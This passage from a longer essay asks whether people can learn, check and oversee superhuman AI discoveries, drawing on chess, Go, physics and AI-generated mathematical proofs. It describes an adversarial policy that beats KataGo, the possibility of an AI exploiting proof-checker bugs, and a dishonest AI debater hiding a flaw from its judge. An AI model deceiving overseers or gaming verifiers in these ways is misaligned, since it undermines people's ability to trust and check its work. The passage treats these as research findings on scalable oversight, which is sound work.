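A company can sample and summarise its own output without asking anyone, but slowing down probably takes an agreement or a law, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. In July 2026 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urged the US government to back an agreement between countries to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned that AI's abilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the day the letter appeared.

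OpenAI accepts part of this view. It says nobody can assume that safety work will keep pace with AI systems. It also says that it will slow or stop development if continuing would be unacceptably risky, and that the decision to proceed should depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from inside the company and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that during the study, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

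Anthropic also redacted a good deal of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the findings harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that outsiders in general depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. An aided society can pool its attention only on what its members can see. If the records stay inside a company, only its staff and a few invited guests might understand them, and the limit on understanding depends on that group rather than on society as a whole.

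People also partly choose how much effort goes into understanding AI. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The Business Times reports that this figure is conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. A company could raise the share. A government could require it to, or could pay for outside researchers and give them a right to see the company's records. Auditing by sampling also needs political backing if the auditors are to have the power to stop a release.

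Political choices also take attention. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that AI adds to the information and complexity that already overload societies, and that societies need to reduce this overload before they can deal with the larger dangers. Lahlou argues this without measuring it, and nobody has shown that legislatures are overloaded in the way that code reviewers are. But if Lahlou is right, the overload that leaves everyone else short of time also affects the people who would have to decide how fast AI should advance.

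## Can people learn what superhuman systems have found?

If the main obstacle to learning what a superhuman system has found is a lack of time and attention, experts who have enough of both should be able to learn it. More time won't help them much if the system's knowledge is foreign to human minds. Chess and Go are good tests of which is true, because programs have been far ahead of people in both games for years, and players who have learned something new can demonstrate it in their games.

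### Teaching four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, began with only the rules of chess and became much stronger than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters. All four hold or have held a world championship title.

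When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network produces thousands of numbers at each of several layers. The program also searches through possible continuations and ends up preferring one. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line of play with a worse one from the same search. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's numbers t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the numbers at the same point in the worse line. They looked for a list of weights v such that

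v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

while keeping the weights as small as possible in total, so that most of them would be zero. The product v · z measures how strongly a concept is present. If it stays higher all the way along the preferred line, the concept may be part of the reason for the plan. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Nobody has to name the concept first, which matters because a search for concepts that people can already name would find only those.

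This procedure produces many candidates, and some are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them twice. They first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected positions that fit the concept and took an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program less than 20% of the time. They trained it on some of the positions, then checked whether it chose the full program's move more often in the others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

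Next, to test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each v from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns typical of grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it better at every number of patterns they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without any description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

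| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if the lessons had no effect and each grandmaster was as likely to do worse as better. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck very unlikely, but that standard error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3 on the ordinary calculation, though Schut and colleagues may have used a different one. If the larger figure is right, the gain is probably still real,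 but the evidence for it is a good deal weaker.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues doubt that players this experienced needed a hint to look for such moves, but they call the result only a proof of concept.

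One of their examples shows more clearly what a person can learn. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where a pawn can attack it, and then retreats to e3. This draws the pawn to h6 and weakens Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it seems. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that works with the pawn on h6 but would leave White losing if the pawn were still on h7. Someone who knows this can say what would change if the position were slightly different.

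The general idea is harder to state. AlphaZero's plan in another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an odd pawn sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two plans share. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called the idea useful but "not natural". So people can partly learn to use a concept, and explain particular moves, before anybody can put the concept into words.

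An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), went further and suggested that humans can ultimately grasp AlphaZero's extra knowledge. The experiment can't establish this for AlphaZero's knowledge in general, because the first filter removed any concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw them. The study shows that some superhuman knowledge is probably teachable, but not how much.

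There is some reason to expect that people can learn a fair amount of what superhuman systems have found. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero therefore already knows some of its concepts. Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between AlphaZero and human players comes from how the program combines concepts and how little weight it gives to some human rules of thumb, such as the value of the pieces.

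### Go players after move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game baffled the commentators. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

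The move pressed down on a white stone from the fifth line in from the edge. Players had long learned to avoid this, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth line. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo, was puzzled at first and then called the move beautiful. Professionals came to explain it by its effect on the rest of the board, in terms any decent club player can follow. White gained something at the side, but the black stone worked with other black stones to build strength in the centre, which was worth more.

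The explanation might not have let anyone find the move. Professionals settled on their explanation after they knew AlphaGo had won, and people are good at inventing reasons for a success. A fairer test is whether Go players have since made better decisions in positions AlphaGo never played.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have made, and found that human decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these became more closely associated with good decisions.

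The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs were responsible, since players could have improved for other reasons. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment among Korean players. Those who were in the army and had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Bilalić and colleagues also cite Choi and others, who found that the quality of decisions rose by over half a percentage point in the first year after a free program came out, and that the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

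Two percentage points is a modest gain, and it leaves people far behind. The best human players have never reached a rating of 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings, and AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3900)/400)) ≈ 0.0006,

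or about one win in 1,600 games. (The rating comes from games against other programs, so this is only a rough guide.) People learned something from the machines and then stopped gaining on them quickly. That could mean that they had absorbed everything a human can use, or only that the rest takes longer than a few years to learn.

Records of human play suggest that the programs' knowledge of Go is less foreign to people than Ke Jie thought. Ke, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and measured how much the distribution of the first two moves changed from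 one year to the next. It changed sharply in 2018, then went back to changing at its usual pace. The programs introduced variations, and a few rare old openings came back, but the main families of openings stayed as they had been since the mid-twentieth century.

Programs that trained without human games ended up with openings much like the ones people already played. When researchers compared such a program's choices with the moves in three centuries of human games, they found more agreement in more recent games. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when people could copy the program, but it had been rising long before. In openings at least, people seem to have been moving slowly toward the kind of play the machines found. Beheim remarks that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary in 1916 and totally alien to players of the feudal era.

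This is stronger evidence about societies than about individuals, because no single player lived through the three centuries. It also provides little evidence about the middle of the game, where most of the difficulty is. And players who share an opening with a program may simply have memorised it.

### A weakness that beginners can understand

People can also use one machine to learn where another goes wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned only how to beat that opponent. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

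The attacker beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when KataGo played at superhuman settings, and in 72% when KataGo carried out ten million steps of search for each move. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, often around a small group of the attacker's own, and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere, as if the ring were safe, until the ring can no longer be saved.

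Once people had seen the trap, experts could set it without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman Go programs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can also easily explain to novices how to defend against it. So an ordinary person can understand something that a superhuman program failed to learn from an enormous number of games. But people needed a machine to find the trap, so it could fairly count as a discovery by people with tools.

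The reason KataGo falls for the trap has been much harder to find. KataGo's developer suggested that its type of network, a convolutional network, judges whether a group is safe by a local method that breaks down on large shapes. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a strong Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, and it fell for the trap too. They now suspect, but haven't shown directly, that the cause is how these programs train. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that evaluates the board differently, so it may settle on a method of judging groups that works only against its own style of play.

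The researchers also tried to fix the weakness. Each program they tested had either been repaired so that it dealt well with the old attack or been built differently from the start. They then trained a new attacker against each one.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on hand-made examples of the trap | 56%, with 65,536 search steps a move for the defender |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% at the same setting |
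| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% at the same setting |

These defences helped. After the nine rounds, a separate attacker won 81% of games when the defender took 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it took 4,096. The extra training on examples also blocked the original attack completely. But most of the successful new attacks were variants of the same trap, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to handle because they learn the idea once, while the programs seem to have learned many separate examples of it.

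People know what the program gets wrong and how to exploit it, but they couldn't predict from this which repairs would work. Anyone who has to make the program safe needs to know that, even though a player doesn't.

### Endings without rules

Chess endgame databases are the best evidence that people can struggle to learn what superhuman systems have found. The 262-move win that made Kasparov laugh was an extreme case, but experts have had trouble with much simpler endings.

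For more than a century, chess players believed that a lone knight could often hold out against two bishops by using a defensive position that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson's database showed that the bishops usually win, though it can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British authority on endings who had founded a magazine about them, tried to master this one. He worked with the AI researcher Donald Michie and could consult the database for perfect answers. He learned a good deal about the ending but never mastered it, and he described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle*, published in 1988.

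Roycroft was close to the ideal student, with rare expertise, a strong motive and an infallible reference. His difficulty is therefore hard to attribute to laziness or a lack of facts, though a team might have done better than he did alone.

Michie's idea of a "human window" helps to explain which methods people can learn. A person can follow a method in her head only if she can both remember it and carry it out. She couldn't memorise a table of answers for chess positions with five pieces. Five pieces can be placed on 64 squares in 64⁵, or about 1.1 billion, ways, and far too many remain even after removing impossible and duplicate positions. The instructions for a program that simply searches may fit on a page, but she couldn't do the calculations. If White has 20 possible moves at each turn and Black has 5, the next six moves by each side can go in 100⁶, or a trillion, ways. At one a second,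 these would take a person over 30,000 years. Methods that people can use lie in between, with a moderate number of rules and a moderate amount of calculation for each.

People can learn to win the chess ending of king and rook against king. A child can learn to fence in the enemy king with the rook, bring up her own king and keep shrinking the space. Perfect play would mate in at most 16 moves, and the child may need twice as many, but she wins. For two bishops against a knight, Roycroft had the computer's table of best moves but found no complete set of rules for winning. We can't tell from his failure whether such rules exist.

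Friedel observed that practice against these tables still helps. Somebody who only wants to win most of the time doesn't need the quickest move in every position, and a good textbook might teach a student most of what they need. Michie was more concerned about machines that control something important, such as a power station, because an operator may need to follow the machine's reasoning within minutes. The window would be much narrower for the operator than for a player with years to study.

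### Detectors that physicists had to decipher

Science has no equivalent of a game's score, and a new discovery may use concepts that scientists don't yet have. Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, worries that AI systems will produce scientific knowledge that people cannot understand. He thinks such systems have no intrinsic reason to keep to human concepts, especially if they form their own research communities. The main danger, in his view, is that useful discoveries will be lost in output that no human institution can sort through or apply. He proposes new places to store AI findings, and systems that explain discoveries rather than make them.

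One of Carter's own examples, the diabetes drug metformin, seems to contradict his claim that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret. Millions of people take it, and doctors have used it for about 70 years without fully understanding how it works, relying on a long record of experiments and trials. Carter allows that legibility comes in degrees, so his claim is perhaps better read as saying that people need to understand a discovery well enough to test and use it, which requires much less than understanding why it works.

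In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari gave physicists a set of computer-produced detector designs to study. The detectors are for gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. The existing LIGO detectors in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves down two four-kilometre arms and compare them when they return. A passing wave changes the length of the arms by much less than the width of a proton.

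Krenn's group described a general detector, a large arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other standard parts with many adjustable settings. The program simulated the detector's sensitivity and repeatedly adjusted the settings to improve it. The resulting designs could survey up to 50 times as much of the universe as the best human design the group compared them with. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could see up to about 3.7 times as far. These results all come from simulation, and building such a detector would take many years and a great deal of money.

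Adhikari has described the first designs as an incomprehensible mess, with no sense of symmetry. Some parts contributed nothing, so the group began by removing parts and checking whether performance dropped. They took months to work out how one of the designs worked. It sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reached the sensor, which reduced the quantum noise in the measurement. Russian physicists had worked on the underlying principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in a detector. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the idea.

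So the most baffling part of that design relied on known physics. Krenn and colleagues found the ideas behind some of their best designs in this way, and put 50 designs in a public collection for other physicists to study. The designs that nobody has explained may depend on something new, or may just need someone to spend a few months studying them. The program can't explain them because it only adjusts settings.

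The physicists could also find out quickly what each part of the design did, which won't be possible with every discovery. They could remove a mirror, run the simulation again and see at once what it had been for. A biologist who wants to know why an AI-designed drug works has to run experiments that may take months each, and she can't remove one part of a living body and leave everything else as it was, so she may learn the reasons far more slowly.

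### What makes a discovery teachable

Most of the teachable discoveries have a short explanation that covers many cases. The trap in Go is the clearest example, since one warning about rings of stones protects a beginner against every variant so far. Move 37 takes a sentence or two to explain. A position in the 262-move ending depends on thousands of others, and the shortest known explanation for the right move is a list of what happens after every alternative. AlphaZero's concepts are in the middle, because people can learn them from examples but can't yet describe them well.

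A discovery is also easier to learn if it combines familiar ideas. Grandmasters already knew about weakened pawns and queen sacrifices, and physicists already knew the theory behind the ring. They had not combined these ideas in that way, or had not thought to try them there. These cases support the view that superhuman knowledge is often new to people rather than beyond their understanding. They are weak evidence about an AI that uses ideas nobody has seen before. They may also be unrepresentative, because researchers are more likely to publish discoveries they managed to explain.

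None of these cases clearly shows something that societies, as well as individuals, are in principle unable to understand. In Go and physics, groups got further than any one person probably would have. The long chess endings come closest, since experts have had the tables for decades and still can't explain the play. But the tables don't contain a deeper understanding that people have missed, and if these endings have no pattern, a superintelligence would also have to look up the answer, as the strongest chess engines already do when few pieces are left.

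A better candidate would be a program that played such an ending perfectly using very little search and far less memory than the table. It would have to rely on some pattern in the positions. If the world's chess players still couldn't learn that pattern after studying the program for years with every tool they wanted, that would be good evidence that a machine can use knowledge that is beyond a whole society. AlphaZero may already contain a few patterns like this among the concepts that Schut and colleagues filtered out. Many of those concepts are probably useless or apply to a single position, but nobody has tried to teach the rest to a grandmaster.

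## Can people check what they do not understand?

Chess players can't explain the longest endings, but they trust the endgame tables because anyone can check an entry against the entries it depends on. If people could check all of an AI's output this well, a society could live fairly safely with AI behaviour it didn't understand, because it would only have to recognise a right answer or a safe plan.

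Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn takes 169 divisions to reach the first factor, 1,009. Checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a machine or a lucky guess. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product on ordinary computers in any reasonable time.

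Computer scientists define the difference between finding a solution and checking one in terms of polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve that quickly, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists think NP is larger, but nobody has proved it, and the gap may be narrower than they assume. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed lower limit on the time any program needs to solve one central problem in NP. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has released the AI's output so that experts can start working out what it means. Even if the disproof is right, finding a solution could still be much harder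 than checking one.

### Thirteen gigabytes of proof

In the 1930s the mathematician Paul Erdős asked about infinite lists in which every term is +1 or −1. You can choose a step size d and add up the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping wherever you like. Erdős conjectured that in every such list, whatever limit you set, some sum of this kind is further from zero than that limit.

If the limit is 1, the list can't reach 12 terms. Any sum of an even number of terms is even, so it has to be zero to stay within the limit. Suppose the first term is +. Then the second must be −, the fourth +, the third −, the sixth +, the fifth −, the tenth + and the ninth −. The twelfth must be − to cancel the sixth. But then the terms at positions 3, 6, 9 and 12 are −, +, − and −, which add up to −2 and break the limit.

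For a limit of 2, nobody found an argument like this. In *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, Konev and Lisitsa (2014) turned the question into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. It found a list of 1,160 terms that stays within the limit, and a proof that no list of 1,161 terms does. Anyone can check the list by computing the sums. The proof took up about 13 gigabytes, which would take a person 26 years to read, day and night, at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume.

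Each step of the proof is about as simple as the ones above, so a short program can check them all. Konev and Lisitsa later made the proof much smaller by using a better encoding (*Computer-Aided Proof of Erdos Discrepancy Properties*, 2014). Other proofs are much larger. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) describes one of more than 200 terabytes, which took about four years of processor time to check, and another of two petabytes, which took about 36 years. Ronald Graham, who had offered $100 for a solution to the problem addressed by the 200-terabyte proof, accepted the proof and paid.

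Meanwhile, people had come to understand the Erdős problem itself much better. Tao (2015) proved the conjecture for every limit in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, a paper that other specialists can read. Two of the proof's three main ingredients came from Polymath5, an online collaboration among mathematicians working on the problem, and a reader's comment on Tao's blog pointed him to a connection with his own recent work. Roughly, the proof first replaces the list with one in which the term at position a × b is the product of the terms at a and b. It then shows that such a list could keep its sums small only by closely resembling certain regular patterns, and that the sums of even these patterns grow without bound.

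Tao's proof doesn't show that the longest list for a limit of 2 has 1,160 terms. People know that only because a computer searched and other computers checked the result. There may be no better explanation for that number, so the result isn't good evidence that the computer understood something people can't.

### What a check in Lean establishes

In 2026, AI systems started producing hundreds of proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

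Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

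Between 40 and 45% of the results came with code in Lean, the language in which Nie and colleagues had rewritten parts of the classification of finite simple groups. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on the author's honesty or competence, or on anyone having understood the proof. If the kernel works properly, any formal statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms.

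People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero among these whole numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made a statement easier to prove than intended would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

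A Lean expert can usually spot such a mistake in a short statement, but checking a longer one can be a big job. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups. To understand the theorem's statement, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, many written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. That is decent evidence, because most mistakes in the definition of, say, the Monster group would probably make the theorem false.

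The code may also prove less than the paper claims. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main result.

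### A right theorem and an unchecked argument

Even when a paper and its Lean version prove the same theorem, their arguments may differ. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time, even if the flow starts out smooth. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical English and a Lean version.

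*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean proof and finds that they are not the same. At one point the written proof controls a quantity with four extra derivatives (measures of how sharply a function varies), while the Lean proof needs five. At another, they reach different bounds by different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a bad proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. Lean had checked a valid proof of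 the theorem, but the proof the user wrote was still wrong.

Hansen thinks OpenAI's Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the code therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to someone trying to learn from the paper, because Lean hasn't checked the steps they are reading.

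### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

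This case was very well suited to checking because the proof is enormous but the statement it proves is short. The statement takes about two lines in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had reviewed it long before Alpöge used it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement rather than an easier one.

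Lean has had at least one bug that could have made it accept a false proof, and an AI might find and exploit another. The communities therefore used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another in about 28 minutes. A person checking one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 23 years. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, made by the company that employs Alpöge, but this hardly matters because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them.

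Most individuals do not have a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier project, 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, people in the Lean community provided the computers.

Understanding is coming more slowly. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he is presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. It also notes that Conrad supervised Alessandro Masullo's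 doctorate. Masullo has spent almost 12 years on his own unfinished proof, without AI and by a completely different approach.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already written a draft that explains the methods in Alpöge's proof. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and the solution must be generally accepted, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains.

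People have understood some of the year's other AI proofs, but others remain obscure. By 19 October, human experts had understood a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his own research. Weeks later he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, considers the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. If she is right, specialists have a good chance of learning it.

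Kim is in roughly the same position as a society that can check an AI's work but can't explain it. He can rely on the theorem, but he can't tell whether the method would work on a similar problem, or what would follow if one of the assumptions were slightly weaker. For many purposes that is enough, and mathematicians have relied on the classification of finite simple groups in this way for decades.

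### Two machines and a judge

Some true claims have no short proof that a judge could check. Suppose an AI says that White can force a win from a certain position in a board game. To prove it, the AI would have to show a good answer to every defence, and the number of defences multiplies with each move. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest having a second AI argue the other side.

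Suppose the game lasts 40 more moves and the player to move always has 30 options. There are 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, ways it can go. Alice claims that White can force a win, and Bob denies it. Alice plays White and Bob plays Black, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and whether White wins. If Alice is right, she has a winning answer to whatever Bob does, and if she is wrong, Bob always has a move that stops her. When both play perfectly, the judge gets the right verdict from one line of play out of 10⁵⁹, without needing to understand why any of the moves was good.

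Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A judge who works in polynomial time can answer only the questions in P by herself. If someone gives her solutions to check, she can answer questions in NP. If two optimal debaters argue before her for a number of rounds polynomial in the question's length, she can answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

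The theorem makes the strong assumption that debaters play perfectly. Suppose Alice is right, but at each of her 20 turns she finds a winning move only 95% of the time. If Bob exploits every mistake, she wins with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the judge usually gets the wrong answer. A real Bob would make mistakes too. The judge must also be able to recognise a win at the end. This is easy in a game, but a debate about economic policy may end with a claim that is nearly as hard to judge as the original one.

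Experiments suggest that debate is most useful when the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a similar benefit when the judge couldn't see the text, but mixed results in tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information.

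Like the tenth-century observer with his blueprint, a judge who hasn't read the story lacks facts that somebody could supply. There is weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the facts but still can't follow the reasoning.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debaters often need to break a big claim into smaller ones. Alice lists the parts, Bob attacks the one he thinks is false, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to decide. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

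Beth Barnes gave an example in 2020 that uses prime numbers. Let x be the product of two 300-digit primes, and let Alice claim, falsely, that x is itself prime. If it weren't, she says, it would have a factor no greater than its square root. She divides the numbers up to that point into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of her million claims is false. Bob knows that x isn't prime, because there are quick tests that show this without finding the factors. But he can't tell which claim is false, and neither can Alice, since nobody knows a practical way to find such large factors. If he picks one at random, he has a one in a million chance of being right. Otherwise Alice defends a true claim and wins the debate. (Here the judge could simply run the quick test herself. Most questions don't come with one.)

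*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice then has to show that an estimate is wrong. In the example, Bob can give every claim a probability of 999,999 in a million. Alice can't improve much on these estimates, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. But together they imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to make her argument fail.

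The protocol protects honest debaters only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Many good arguments are stable. For example, a conclusion supported by a dozen studies can still hold if any one of them is wrong. A long mathematical proof is not stable, because a single false step invalidates it. If Bob can't distinguish an honest proof with a million steps from one with a hidden gap, he may have to give both the same estimates. Formal proofs don't need the protocol's protection, since Lean can check every step, but informal arguments of that length might.

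### Watching a stronger player

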